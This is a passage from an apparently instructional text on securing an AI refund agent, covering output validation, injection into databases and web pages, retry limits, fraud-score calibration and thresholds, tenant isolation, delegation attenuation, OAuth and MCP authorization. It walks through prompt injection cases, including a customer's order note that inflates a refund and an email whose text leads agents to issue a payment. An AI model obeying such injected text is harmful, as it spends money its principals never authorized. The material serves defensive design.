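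The €400 proposal passes all of these checks. It is valid JSON, order 7731 exists, and €400 is a plausible amount for a shop that sells things for up to €1,000. The error only shows up when the code fetches the order from the shop's database and finds that the customer paid €40.

| Amount proposed for order 7731 | Schema | Allowed values | Trusted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| "forty euros" | fails: text instead of a number | not reached | not reached |
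| −40 | passes | fails: below zero | not reached |
| 400 | passes | passes | fails: the customer paid €40 |
| 40 | passes | passes | passes |

The code has to fetch the amount paid, €40, itself. If it instead compared the refund with an amount-paid field in the tool call, both numbers would come from the model. An injected note that made the order appear to cost €400 would lead the model to fill in both fields consistently. Not everything in the shop's own database is trustworthy. The payment service supplied the amount paid, but a customer may have written the note.

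The comparison must also account for earlier refunds. If the customer paid *P* and has already received *R*, a new refund *r* should satisfy 0 < *r* ≤ *P* − *R*. Without *R* in the comparison, the customer could receive €40 again every day.

This check ensures only that a refund is no larger than what the customer paid, less any earlier refunds. The amount can still be wrong. If the customer asked for €15 because one item arrived broken and the model proposes €40, the proposal passes and the shop loses €25. Authorization determines whether this customer may request a refund on this order, and a fraud score would be another separate check.

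The shop can avoid some of these errors by giving the model less to write. If the shop only offers full refunds, the tool needs just an order number, and code can look up the amount. For partial refunds, the model could list the returned items and let code add up their prices. The model might still list the wrong items, but it could no longer add an extra zero to the refund amount.

Replies to customers are harder to validate because a sentence has no amount field. If the agent writes "you will receive €400", a check on tool calls won't catch it. A safer design uses a fixed template for the confirmation and fills in the amount from the completed refund.

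### How often valid outputs are wrong

Li (2026), in *When JSON Is Not Enough*, measured the gap between valid and correct outputs on restaurant orders. As with refunds, software would act on the result. The test used 300 invented orders from a seven-item menu. Four open models turned each order into JSON twice, once with the schema only in the prompt and once with the provider enforcing it. An answer counted as correct only if every detail matched.

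| Model, with schema enforced | Matches schema | Fully correct | Accepts an order it should not |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100% | 81.3% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 36.0% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3 30B | 100% | 30.7% | 14.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 100% | 2.0% | 41.7% |

Qwen3 ordered two bowls with avocado when the request was "Two vegan bowls, only one with avocado". The JSON was valid and both bowls were on the menu. Gemma accepted an order for satay noodles from a customer who had just said he was allergic to peanuts.

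Enforcing the schema raised the share of Llama's outputs that matched it from 68.7% to 100% and reduced unsafe acceptances from 13.3% to 8.3%. The share of fully correct orders rose by only 4.3 points, which could be chance. GPT-OSS 120B did slightly worse with enforcement (81.3%) than without it (83.0%), which could also be chance.

The correctness figures look worse than they are, because leaving out a default size counts as a failure. With the schema enforced, GPT-OSS 120B made some error in nearly a fifth of the orders but never accepted one that it should have refused. Li also warns against reading the rates as estimates for real restaurants, since the orders are synthetic and each conversation has only one turn.

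Singh and colleagues found a similar gap with larger commercial models. GPT-5.4 matched the schema on 99.97% of the text records, but only 48.6% of its answers were right in every field. The highest share of individual values correct was 83.0% on text, by GLM-4.7, and 23.7% on meeting transcripts. *LLMStructBench* (2026), which scores a document's validity separately from the accuracy of its contents, also reports a mismatch between the two.

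These scores probably understate how accurate a refund agent would be today. The scoring counts "USA" as wrong if the reference answer is "United States", the researchers turned off the models' reasoning where they could, and stronger models have come out since. Copying an order number from a short message is also much easier than extracting facts from a long meeting. A better model will produce fewer wrong values, but the schema check still can't detect them.

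### Safe handling at the destination

A value can be correct and still cause harm when another program reads it. The refund tool might have a text field for the reason, which the model might fill with "the customer's parcel never arrived". If the code pastes this text into a database command, the apostrophe ends the quoted text early, and the database tries to run the rest as part of the command. Here the result is an error, but an attacker who chooses the words carefully could change or delete records.

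A parameterized query avoids this by sending the command and the values separately. The command contains placeholders, and the database treats whatever arrives in them as data. OWASP recommends parameterized queries for every database operation that involves model output. But they only help if a programmer wrote the command. If the model writes the whole command and a user asks it to delete every table, parameterizing the query won't prevent the deletion.

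The same reason might appear on a web page that the shop's staff use. If the reason contains a script, perhaps copied from an order note, the browser of anyone who opens the page could run it. The code should therefore escape the text for HTML, the language of web pages, by replacing characters such as "<" with sequences that the browser displays but does not interpret. Parameterized queries don't prevent this problem because they store the script unchanged. The code has to escape the text in the way each destination requires.

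Generated commands are the most dangerous kind of output. OWASP warns that passing model output to a system shell, or to a function that runs text as code, can let an attacker run any program on the server. A refund agent doesn't need to run generated commands, because the model can choose from a short list of operations and supply the values, and ordinary code can carry out the operation. Coding agents do have to run what the model writes, so their developers need an isolated environment where a bad command can do little damage.

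File paths and web addresses need their own checks. *AgentLens* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a missing address check in Aider, a coding agent. In the test, a project's README file gave an internal cloud address as the location of some documentation, and the task told Aider to fetch it. Aider asks the user to confirm before fetching an address, but its code did not check whether the address pointed to an internal machine. Few people would recognise such an address, so the user's confirmation was not a substitute for that check.

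### The Agent Audit scan

A scan reported by Nian and colleagues suggests that many developers skip these checks. It used Agent Audit, a program that examines an agent's code without running it, on six open-source projects: OpenHands, Generative Agents, SWE-agent, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct. Of the 617 security findings, 64% concerned tools that accept unvalidated input from the model. Agent Audit rated 269 findings (44%) as critical and placed 134 in its highest confidence tier.

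*Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes a program that marks values from untrusted sources, such as a function's parameters, and follows them through the code. If one reaches a dangerous operation, such as a system command or a database query, the program reports a finding with a confidence score. The score starts at 0.90 for a finding inside a tool and 0.55 for one in ordinary code. If the code cleans the value first, the program multiplies the score by 0.20, which lowers 0.90 to 0.18. The program hides findings that score below 0.30, so it would hide this one.

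Agent Audit follows data only within a single function. If one function validates the amount and another sends the payment, Agent Audit can't connect the two and may report a problem that doesn't exist. It can also miss a real problem that spans two functions. On a benchmark its developers built, it found 40 of 42 known vulnerabilities and raised 6 false alarms.

Static findings like these may not be exploitable, because an attacker may have no way to reach the suspicious line or another safeguard may block the attack. Lv and colleagues ran Agent Audit on two other projects, Aider and Langflow, and checked its findings by hand. They confirmed three vulnerabilities in Aider and none in Langflow. Many of the Aider findings were false positives, and in Langflow Agent Audit had reported dummy keys in test files as leaked credentials. Lv and colleagues' own tool, which tries to trigger each suspected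 weakness in a running agent, found eight vulnerabilities in Aider and eleven in Langflow. They have an interest in making a competing tool look weak, but the dummy keys are still a good example of a static finding that can't be exploited.

Nobody has published a count of how many of the 617 findings an attacker could use. The three people who wrote the Agent Audit paper also co-wrote the report of the scan. Several of the six projects are research code. Some are also built to run what a model writes, so their unvalidated input partly results from their purpose. The scan is reasonable evidence that developers often leave out validation, but it cannot show how often this leads to harm.

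### Rejecting, retrying and escalating

When an output fails a check, the code can reject it, ask the model to try again, or pass the case to a person.

Li recommends failing closed, which means the action does not go ahead if the check fails or cannot run. If the order database is down, the code can't compare €400 with anything, so it should block the action. He also advises against repairing safety-critical fields automatically and prefers asking a clarifying question. Reducing €400 to €40 would rest on a guess about what the customer wanted and might hide an injection.

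A retry works well for errors of form, such as a missing field or a misspelt currency, which the model can correct after the code returns the error message. It is less reliable when the value was wrong. After reading that €400 exceeds the €40 paid, the model may propose €40 because that is the right refund, or because the message showed the largest amount that would pass validation. The customer might have wanted €15. Shop A could show him the amount and ask him to confirm it before the code continues.

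Retries also give wrong outputs more chances to pass the checks. If each attempt independently has a probability *p* of producing a wrong output that the checks miss, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 1%, this is about 3% for three attempts and 63% for a hundred. Real attempts are not independent, and the loop normally stops at the first output that passes, but an attacker benefits from every extra attempt.

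Some agents have no effective limit. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could keep calling a model or a tool without a firm bound. Their program reported 74 cases, and manual review confirmed 68 of them in 47 projects. In one of these projects, Bisheng, the code keeps calling the model and stops only when the model's output contains no request for a web search. Each round adds to the conversation, so each call costs more than the last.

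Fewer than 1% of the projects had a confirmed case, although the search covered only loops that are visible in source code. Popular agent frameworks already offer limits on the number of rounds, but Hou and colleagues found that developers leave them out, set them badly or put them where they don't cover the loop. Nested limits can also multiply. If the message queue delivers a request three times, each delivery runs the agent's workflow three times, and the validator allows three attempts per run, the model gets 27 attempts. The shop should keep one count of attempts for the customer's whole request, and two or three are probably enough for a refund.

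If the last attempt fails, the code can escalate to a person. Aegis, the program whose delay Nian and colleagues measured, allows a tool call, blocks it, or marks it as pending until somebody reviews it. It stopped all 48 attacks in a prepared set but wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, a shop with 500 refunds a day would have about six false alarms daily. That is manageable, but a much higher rate would encourage staff to approve everything without looking.

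The log needs a separate entry for every attempt, including failed ones. OWASP's *Input threats* recommends monitoring it for unusually high refusal rates. Developers can also use the failures as test cases. If the log keeps each output with the validator's decision, they can rerun the same requests after changing the prompt and see whether the model still makes the same mistakes, such as adding a zero.

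### When the data changes after the check

A check is valid only for the data the code read at the time. Suppose the customer asks the agent for his €40 while an employee of shop A is refunding the same order by hand. Both programs read the order, find no earlier refund, and then approve and pay €40, so the customer receives €80. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error.

Checking again just before paying makes the gap shorter but does not close it. The usual solution is to have the database check the amount and reserve it in a single step:

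```
UPDATE orders
SET refunded = refunded + 40
WHERE id = 7731 AND refunded + 40 <= paid
```

The database makes the change only if the condition still holds, and it handles competing changes to the same order one after the other. The first request changes the row. With the second, another €40 would exceed the amount paid, so the database changes nothing and the code refuses the refund. This works only if the employee's program uses the same step.

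Long delays cause similar problems. If a refund waits from Friday to Monday for a manager's approval, the customer's bank may have reversed the payment in the meantime. The code should repeat the checks on Monday and execute the stored arguments that the manager approved, because asking the model to write the tool call again could produce a different amount.

The reservation and the payment happen in different systems, so one can succeed while the other fails. If the payment service declines the refund, the code can release the reserved €40. If the connection drops before the outcome is known, the code should keep the reservation until the service confirms whether the refund was paid, because releasing it too early would allow a second payment.

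## Turning a score into an action

The €40 refund on order 7731 passes every validation check, but the customer could still be lying when he says the parcel never came. The code can't check this by comparing two numbers in a database, so many shops use a fraud model to score each request. Somebody then has to decide which scores are high enough to stop a payment.

### When a score is a probability

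Some scores only rank requests from less to more suspicious. Stripe describes its score as an indication of risk level, so a shop should not read a 75 as a 75% chance of fraud.

A shop can read a score as a probability only if the model is calibrated, meaning that among all requests with score *s*, a share *s* really are fraudulent:

$$P(\text{fraud} \mid \text{score} = s) = s$$

*Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with weather forecasts from 1920. On 15 occasions the forecaster put the chance of rain between 40% and 49%, and it rained on 8 of them, or 53%, so his forecasts in that range were slightly too low. No single forecast could have revealed this, because a 45% chance of rain is consistent with either a wet or a dry day.

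A shop can test its fraud model in the same way, by grouping past requests by score and counting the frauds in each group. If 1,000 requests scored about 0.10 and only 30 were fraudulent, the model overestimates the risk in that range. The shop can correct this with a calibration map, a curve that converts each raw score into the observed fraud rate, here 0.10 into 0.03. It should fit the curve to cases that were not in the model's training data. Silva Filho and colleagues show that the popular logistic curve suits underconfident models but can make overconfident ones worse.

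Calibration alone does not make a model useful. If 1% of requests are fraudulent, a model that gives every request a score of 0.01 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't distinguish fraudulent requests from legitimate ones.

### The cost-based threshold

With a calibrated probability, the shop can work out the threshold from the costs of its two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that a request is fraudulent, *C*<sub>FP</sub> the cost of holding an honest request (a false positive) and *C*<sub>FN</sub> the cost of missing a fraud (a false negative). Holding the request costs something only if the customer is honest, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*<sub>FP</sub>. Allowing it costs something only if he is not, so its expected cost is *pC*<sub>FN</sub>. The shop should hold the request when holding is cheaper:

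$$(1-p)\,C_{FP} < p\,C_{FN} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

Suppose holding an honest request costs shop A €5 in staff time and goodwill, and missing a fraud costs €45 (the €40 refund plus €5 in fees). The threshold is 5/(5 + 45), or 0.10, so the shop should hold a request with a 15% chance of fraud even though the customer is probably honest.

The threshold should also vary with the amount. For a €400 refund with the same fees, a missed fraud costs €405, and the threshold falls to about 0.012. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a similar example for card payments. Refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20, refusing a fraudulent one gains it $20, approving a fraudulent one loses the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of the amount. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the chance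 of fraud exceeds about 15%, and a $1,000 payment if it exceeds about 4%.

The formula gives bad decisions if the probabilities are wrong. Suppose the model gives a group of requests a score of 0.30 when only 5% of them are fraudulent. The shop would hold them all at an expected cost of €4.75 each, although allowing them would cost only €2.25 each. A shop that doesn't trust its probabilities can instead try different thresholds on past cases and keep the one with the lowest total cost. But as Silva Filho and colleagues point out, it would have to repeat the search whenever its costs changed, whereas it can use a calibrated score with any costs.

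### Why most flags can be wrong

The share of correct flags depends heavily on how common fraud is. If 1% of 100,000 requests are fraudulent, a detector that catches 90% of frauds and wrongly flags 2% of honest requests will produce 900 correct flags and 1,980 wrong ones, so about 31% of its flags will be correct.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
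| Honest | 1,980 | 97,020 | 99,000 |
| Total | 2,880 | 97,120 | 100,000 |

Only 900 of the 2,880 flags, or about 31%, are right. The detector is far more likely to flag a fraudster than an honest customer, but there are 99 honest customers for every fraudster.

Holding all the flagged requests can still be worthwhile, and at shop A's costs it would prevent €40,500 of losses and cost €9,900 in held honest requests. If fraud were rare enough, using the same detector this way would lose money. ByteByteGo's *How Stripe Detects Fraudulent Transactions Within 100 ms* puts online payment fraud at roughly 1 in 1,000 transactions. At that rate the detector would catch 90 frauds and flag 1,998 honest requests, so only about 4% of its flags would be right. Holding all the flagged requests would then prevent €4,050 of losses and cost €9,990.

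### Why "blocked" is not enough

Suppose the software allows a customer's refund in May and blocks a similar one in June. If the log contains only "allowed" and "blocked", nobody can tell him why. Here are three possible explanations:

| | May | June: new model | June: new rule | June: override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Threshold | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
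| Model version | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Rule version | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Override | none | none | none | blocked by manager |
| Result | allowed | blocked | blocked | blocked |

An override is a decision by a person or a separate rule that replaces the decision the score would have produced. If the log didn't record the override, the last column would look like a software fault, because the score of 0.08 is below the threshold. For the second column, an investigator could run model version 4 on the June request to check whether the new model or the customer's behaviour raised the score.

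Thresholds can also change without anyone editing them directly. When a shop changes its overall risk setting, Stripe changes which controls are active and the threshold of each, so the record should include the setting as well as the thresholds. OWASP recommends logging changes to models, prompts and safeguards as separate events, which makes it easier to find the cause of a sudden rise in blocks.

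A missing score needs its own value in the log. Stripe's sample record for a payment it couldn't evaluate because of an error shows the risk as "unknown" and the payment as authorized. A shop that stored this as a score of 0 would later count the payment among its safest. Stripe also alters the reported score for a small subset of payments to measure its models' performance, so even a correctly copied score may differ from the one the model produced.

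### Allow, review or block

With a single threshold, the software treats a request scoring 0.11 the same as one scoring 0.95. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support*, a 2026 benchmark paper, criticises traditional cost-sensitive methods because they force a decision on every case, however uncertain the prediction. The usual alternative is to add a third outcome, human review. For example, on some plans Stripe lets a shop send elevated-risk payments to a review queue instead of simply allowing them.

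The same cost comparison gives both thresholds. Suppose a review costs shop A €2 and is always correct, and blocking an honest customer costs €5 as before. Review is cheaper than allowing the request when 45*p* > 2, so when *p* is above about 0.04. It is cheaper than blocking when 5(1 − *p*) > 2, so when *p* is below 0.60. The shop should therefore allow requests below 0.04, block those above 0.60 and review the rest.

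Review helps most when the score is least useful for choosing between allowing and blocking a request. At a probability of 0.10, either choice has an expected cost of €4.50, while a review costs €2. Review also limits the effect of a wrong score, because a request in the middle band is only delayed until somebody looks at it. The code must therefore leave unreviewed refunds unpaid, rather than release them when a timer runs out.

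Reviewers make mistakes. If they miss one fraud in five, a review costs 2 + 9*p* on average, and the band worth reviewing shrinks to about 0.06 to 0.21. It may narrow further if staff can't properly review that many cases in a day.

### When scores drift

A calibrated model can become miscalibrated even if nobody touches it. The simplest cause is a change in the base rate, the overall share of requests that are fraudulent. Elkan derives how a probability *p* that was correct at base rate *b* changes when the base rate becomes *b*′:

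$$p' = \frac{b'\,(p - pb)}{b - pb + b'p - bb'}$$

If fraud rises from 1% to 3% of requests, a request with a score of 0.10 has about a 25% chance of being fraudulent. To keep holding requests with more than a 10% chance of fraud, the shop would have to lower its threshold on the old score to about 0.035.

The formula is valid only if the proportion of frauds is all that has changed. If fraudsters adopt a trick the model has never seen, the shop has to recalibrate on recent cases, but it must first wait for cardholders to notice and dispute fraudulent payments. Manapat's *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, an older conference talk about Stripe's fraud system, describes waiting about 60 days, so a check in December would use October's payments.

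The shop can immediately compare today's scores with last month's. This reveals a broken data feed or an unannounced model update, but a rise in scores could also mean there is more fraud.

### Blocked requests have no outcome

Recalibration requires knowing which requests were fraudulent, but the log often contains this only for requests the shop allowed. If the software blocks a refund, the shop may never learn whether the customer was honest. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Medicine has long had a version of it, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes as verification bias. When only some patients receive the definitive examination, a test can look more or less accurate than it is.

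In the example of 100,000 requests, suppose shop A blocks everything the detector flags. It eventually learns that 100 of the 97,120 allowed requests were fraudulent, but it never learns how many of the 2,880 blocked requests were. The detector's catch rate could be anything from 0%, if all the blocked requests were honest, to about 97%, if all of them were fraudulent. The log also contains no confirmed false positives, no matter how many honest customers the shop turned away.

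The gap also makes later models worse. Manapat recounts that Stripe trained a new model a year after the first, with the same method and features, and it did much worse in validation. Fraudsters had changed their behaviour somewhat, but he attributes the size of the drop to the first model, which had blocked payments and so changed the data the second one learned from.

A score that matches past decisions may still be wrong, because those decisions may be wrong. In one task from *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on simulated company data, GPT-6 Astra was asked to find delivery couriers who stole orders. It used a risk engine's past deactivations and confirmed theft cases as its labels, and its models predicted those labels very well. But the labels were reliable in only one direction, so a high score against them didn't show that the agent had found the thieves. The prompt had recommended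 this history, so the example doesn't show that the agent would choose poor labels unprompted.

The most direct remedy is to let a few blocked requests through at random and see which are fraudulent. Manapat describes releasing 5% of them and counting each one 20 times. For shop A, that would mean releasing 144 of the 2,880 flagged requests. About 45 would be fraudulent, which scales up to 900 frauds among all the flagged requests. Adding the 100 known misses brings the total to 1,000 frauds, so the correct catch rate is 90%.

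The 45 frauds would cost about €2,000, and sparing 99 honest customers would save about €500. With only 144 cases, the shop could estimate only that between 24% and 39% of its flags were right. Releasing more requests would narrow that range but cost more.

Manapat's improved version releases more requests near the threshold, where the model is least certain, and almost none at the highest scores. Each released request is then weighted by one divided by its chance of release, so a request with a 20% chance counts five times. The software has to log that chance, the action the score would normally trigger and the action it took. Without the chance of release, nobody can weight the cases correctly afterwards. The shop could also exclude large refunds from these releases to limit its losses, but it would then learn nothing about errors on them.

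Other remedies avoid paying out money on purpose:

- Experts can judge what the missing outcome would have been. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for patients whose treatment decisions hid whether they would have recovered. It needs skilled staff, and their judgements are still guesses.
- A second model can predict the missing outcomes, as in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026). This is cheap, but the second model also learns from allowed requests and may be wrong about the blocked ones.
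- The shop can report a range instead of a single figure, the approach of *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026). Without further assumptions the range may be too wide to use, like the 0% to 97% above.

Random release is probably the best choice for small refunds, because the loss on each is small and the real outcome can be observed. It would be a poor choice where one missed case could cause serious harm.

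### A language model's stated confidence

A shop without a fraud model might ask its agent how likely a refund request is to be honest. The agent will produce a number, perhaps 90%, but that number needs the same testing as any other score.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) tested 11 models on several sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their answers and were right 79% of the time. They were underconfident on easy questions and most overconfident on hard ones. In the hardest version of one task, the models had to guess a person's age at death to within a year from only their sex and a minimum age. They stated 34.2% confidence on average, but the true probability was 9.6%. Disputed refunds are the hard cases, so a model's stated confidence is likely to be least accurate where a shop would rely on it most.

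Newer models do not reliably solve the problem. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and measured the average squared gap between stated confidence and the result, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103. Random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% would score 0.1875, and five models did worse. The worst score, 0.367, came from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the most recent Google models tested.

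A model's confidence can be useful for ranking cases even when it is too high. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimated its chances of settling 87 open mathematical conjectures at 62% on average, but settled only 9 (10%). It settled 4 of the 17 that it had rated at 75% or higher, and 5 of the other 70. The model had chosen problems that it thought it had at least an even chance of solving, which probably exaggerates its overconfidence. A shop could use estimates like these to decide which cases to review first, but a cost-based threshold would fail badly because it requires accurate probabilities.

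None of these studies tested fraud, so the shop has to calibrate the number on its own refunds. It also has to recalibrate when it changes the prompt, because earlier research summarised in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that wording strongly affects stated confidence. The customer can influence the number too, since the model reads his message before giving it.

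### Keeping exact scores from callers

Displaying an exact score helps an attacker improve a fraudulent request. Suppose the refund page displays the fraud score, and his first message gets 0.62. He changes one detail and gets 0.58, so he keeps the change and tries another. After each attempt, he can see whether he is getting closer to 0.10. If the page displays only "we need to check this request", most of his changes produce no visible difference.

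OWASP recommends rounding scores, giving broad ranges or leaving scores out of responses, unless users need them, as a doctor might. For the refund agent, the code should log the exact score but keep it out of the model's input, because the agent could repeat anything in that input to the customer.

Hiding the score only slows an attacker. He can still submit many similar requests and note which ones succeed, and OWASP estimates that evading a model this way takes thousands of queries if he knows nothing about its internals. Limiting attempts slows him further, and the log may reveal the near-identical requests. Neither the limit nor the log helps if he has practised on a similar model of his own, since he may then need only one attempt.

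## Authorizing the action for the right caller and tenant

A fraud score estimates how likely a customer is to be lying, but an honest customer can also request a refund he isn't entitled to. Authentication only establishes who he is, so the software must also check whether he may have a refund on this order through this shop.

### A refund on the other shop's order

Suppose customer 1182 of shop A also buys from shop B. He paid shop B €60 for order 5520, and shop B refused to take it back because its return period had ended. He opens the chat on shop A's website, where the return period is longer, and asks for a refund on order 5520. The model proposes a €60 refund.

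The refund request passes validation because order 5520 exists, he paid €60 for it and he has had no earlier refund. He also placed the order himself, so the request would pass a check that only compared his name with the name on the order.

The outcome now depends on which credential the software uses. Many systems give an agent one service account (an account for a program rather than a person), which here could issue refunds for every shop. The payment service recognises the account, finds that it may refund order 5520, and sends the money. Shop B loses €60 on a return it had already refused, although nobody stole a password or broke into a system.

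This is a confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own authority for someone who lacks it. Shop B authorized the agent to refund shop B's orders so that the agent could serve people who contact shop B. The agent used that authority for someone who contacted shop A.

If the software instead uses a credential that covers only shop A's orders, the payment service rejects the refund. This works even if the model misunderstands the request and the programmers forgot to compare the two shops, because an agent working for shop A has no authority over shop B's money.

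With agents, the person who benefits may never contact the system. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text asking for a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without indicating that the original task was read-only. The payment service then receives a valid credential and pays, because it cannot detect that the request came from the text of an email.

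### Taking the tenant from the login

The software has to know which shop a request concerns before it can choose a credential. A programmer might let the model supply this:

```
{"tenant": "shop-b", "order": "5520", "amount": 60, "currency": "EUR"}
```

If the code uses the tenant field to choose the credential, the model's output determines which shop's money is spent, and a customer can influence that output by mentioning shop B. Separate credentials for each shop don't prevent this, because the code will fetch shop B's.

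The refund tool should therefore have no tenant field. The code should take the tenant from the authenticated session, which the server created when the customer logged in on shop A's website. An employee who works for both shops can choose one at login, and the server can check that she works there before creating a session for that shop alone.

Reads need the same restriction as refunds, because an agent that can open shop B's orders can disclose them. The simplest method is to put the session's tenant into every database query:

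```
SELECT paid, refunded FROM orders
WHERE id = 5520 AND tenant = :session_tenant
```

For a session at shop A, this query returns nothing. The agent should reply as it would for an order number that doesn't exist, since "that order belongs to shop B" would reveal something about shop B's business. The log should keep the order number and the session's tenant so that an investigator with wider access can later find out whose order it was.

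Programmers can easily overlook caches, which store earlier results for reuse. *ElephantBroker* (2026) describes an agent runtime that stores its authorization decisions and returns them in under 5 milliseconds when the same tool and arguments recur. If a cache like this ignored the tenant, permission for shop B's session to refund order 5520 would also apply to the same request from shop A. The code should store and look up each decision by tenant and caller as well as by tool and arguments, and discard stored decisions when permissions change.

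An ordinary bug can break the isolation between tenants. In June 2025 Asana, which makes project-management software, took its MCP server offline after finding a flaw that could have exposed one organisation's data to MCP users at other organisations. The company attributed the exposure to a fault in its own software, not an attack. Stronger passwords would not have helped, because the people who could have seen the data were legitimate users.

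Developers can look for such bugs by creating two test shops and having each one request every kind of object that belongs to the other. Every request should fail, and developers should rerun the test after each release. The test should cover search results, caches and the agent's memory as well as direct requests for an order.

### Five layers of principals

Surapani and colleagues arrange the principals in an agent system into five layers according to where authority comes from.

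| Layer | Principal | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human user | customer 1182 |
| 1 | Operator or deployer | shop A, and the company that runs the agent |
| 2 | Orchestrator, the agent that plans the task | the refund agent |
| 3 | Sub-agents, which do parts of the task | an agent that checks deliveries with the courier |
| 4 | Tool endpoints | the order database and the payment service |

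A refund needs authority from both of the top two layers. The customer may ask for money back only on his own orders, and the shop decides which refunds it allows. The agent should be authorized to issue only refunds that meet both conditions.

The hierarchy has no separate layer for tenants. Shops A and B are both in layer 1, so a rule that "the operator must allow the refund" is incomplete unless it specifies which operator. The refund on order 5520 goes wrong because the wrong operator authorized the agent to issue it.

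A complete record would link every action in layer 4 to a person in layer 0. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace their agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. The rest may have valid logins for every agent but still be unable to tell who wanted a particular action.

### Narrowing authority at each delegation

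Each principal should pass on no more authority than it has, and normally much less. If $A_i$ is the set of actions that the principal at step *i* may take, then:

$$A_{i+1} \subseteq A_i$$

Security researchers call this attenuation. For the €40 refund on order 7731, it could work like this:

| Holder | May do | Until |
|---|---|---|
| Shop A | read and refund any order at shop A | it leaves the system |
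| Customer 1182's session | read his own orders and request refunds on them | 30 minutes after login |
| Refund agent | read order 7731 and refund up to €40 on it | the task ends, or after 10 minutes |
| Delivery agent | read the delivery status of order 7731 | 2 minutes pass |

The delivery agent reads messages from the courier, which could contain an injected instruction. Even if the agent obeys one, it can only read a delivery status. If it had been given a copy of the refund agent's credential, it could have sent money.

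Authority tends to widen because information gets lost between agents, as when the finance agent never received the invoice task's read-only restriction. Surapani and colleagues call this widening "authority drift."

Macaroons are tokens that make narrowing hard to undo. Anyone who holds a macaroon can add a restriction, called a caveat, without contacting the issuer. Adding caveat $c$ replaces the token's signature $s$ with a new one:

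$$s_{i+1} = \text{HMAC}(s_i,\, c_{i+1})$$

HMAC combines a secret key with text to produce a code that nobody can feasibly reverse. The refund agent could add the caveats "order 7731 only" and "read only" and pass on the new signature. The delivery agent can't recover the old signature, so it can't remove either caveat, but it can add more. The service that issued the macaroon has the first key, so it can check the macaroon by recomputing the whole chain of signatures.

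The method only works if the service that receives the macaroon can interpret its caveats. A caveat such as "order 7731 only" is easy to interpret, but "only what is needed to help this customer" is hard. Surapani and colleagues conclude that this family of tokens fully guarantees narrowing within its own scope, but they found no agent framework that applies it all the way from the user to the tool.

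### Access tokens and token exchange

Most organisations delegate access with OAuth, a standard in which programs use access tokens issued by an authorization server instead of someone's password. A token typically has a subject (the person it concerns), a scope (what it permits), an audience (the service that may accept it) and an expiry time.

An ordinary access token works for whoever holds it. A thief can use a five-minute token for at most five minutes, so a short lifetime limits the damage. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) warns that attackers may find tokens in a server's logs. The inference record should therefore contain an identifier for the token, never the token itself.

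Scopes are usually too broad for a refund agent. A scope such as "create refunds" doesn't specify the order or the amount. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests allows structured details, which might look like this:

```
{"type": "refund", "tenant": "shop-a", "order": "7731",
 "max_amount": 40, "currency": "EUR"}
```

The payment service must interpret these fields in the same way as the authorization server, and no standard defines such fields for refunds.

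Token exchange lets a program swap one token for another that is suited to the next service. For the €40 refund, the steps are:

1. The customer logs in to shop A. The software receives a token that lets the refund agent's service read his orders and request refunds on them.
2. After the checks allow the refund, the software sends this token to the authorization server and asks for one that the payment service will accept.
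3. The authorization server checks the first token and its own policy. It issues a second token for a refund of up to €40 on order 7731, valid for two minutes, with the customer as the subject and the agent as the party acting for him.
4. The software sends the second token to the payment service, which would have rejected the first because its audience was a different service.

Exchanging a token doesn't automatically narrow its permissions. The authorization server decides what the new token permits, and a carelessly written policy could let it do more than the old token did. Surapani and colleagues rate OAuth as having no built-in attenuation.

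Expiry times also only approximate when a task ends. The second token stays valid for more than a minute after a quick refund, and a faulty retry could reuse it, so the payment service should accept it only once.

### The Model Context Protocol's rules

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Its current rules are in the 28 July revision of *Authorization* (2026). WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software, described that revision as current in September.

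Authorization is optional in MCP. Servers that use it over the web should follow rules based on OAuth. A server that exchanges messages directly with a program on the same machine should instead take its credentials from its environment.

When an agent's software first contacts a protected server without a token, the server refuses and returns a pointer to its authorization server, often with the scopes it requires. The software sends the user there to log in and give consent, receives a token, and includes it in every later request. Several rules limit where that token works:

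- The software must name the server it wants the token for, both when it asks for authorization and when it asks for the token.
- The server must check that it is the token's intended audience and reject any other token.
- The server must not pass the token on to another service. If the refund server calls the payment service, it needs a separate token from the payment service's own authorization server.
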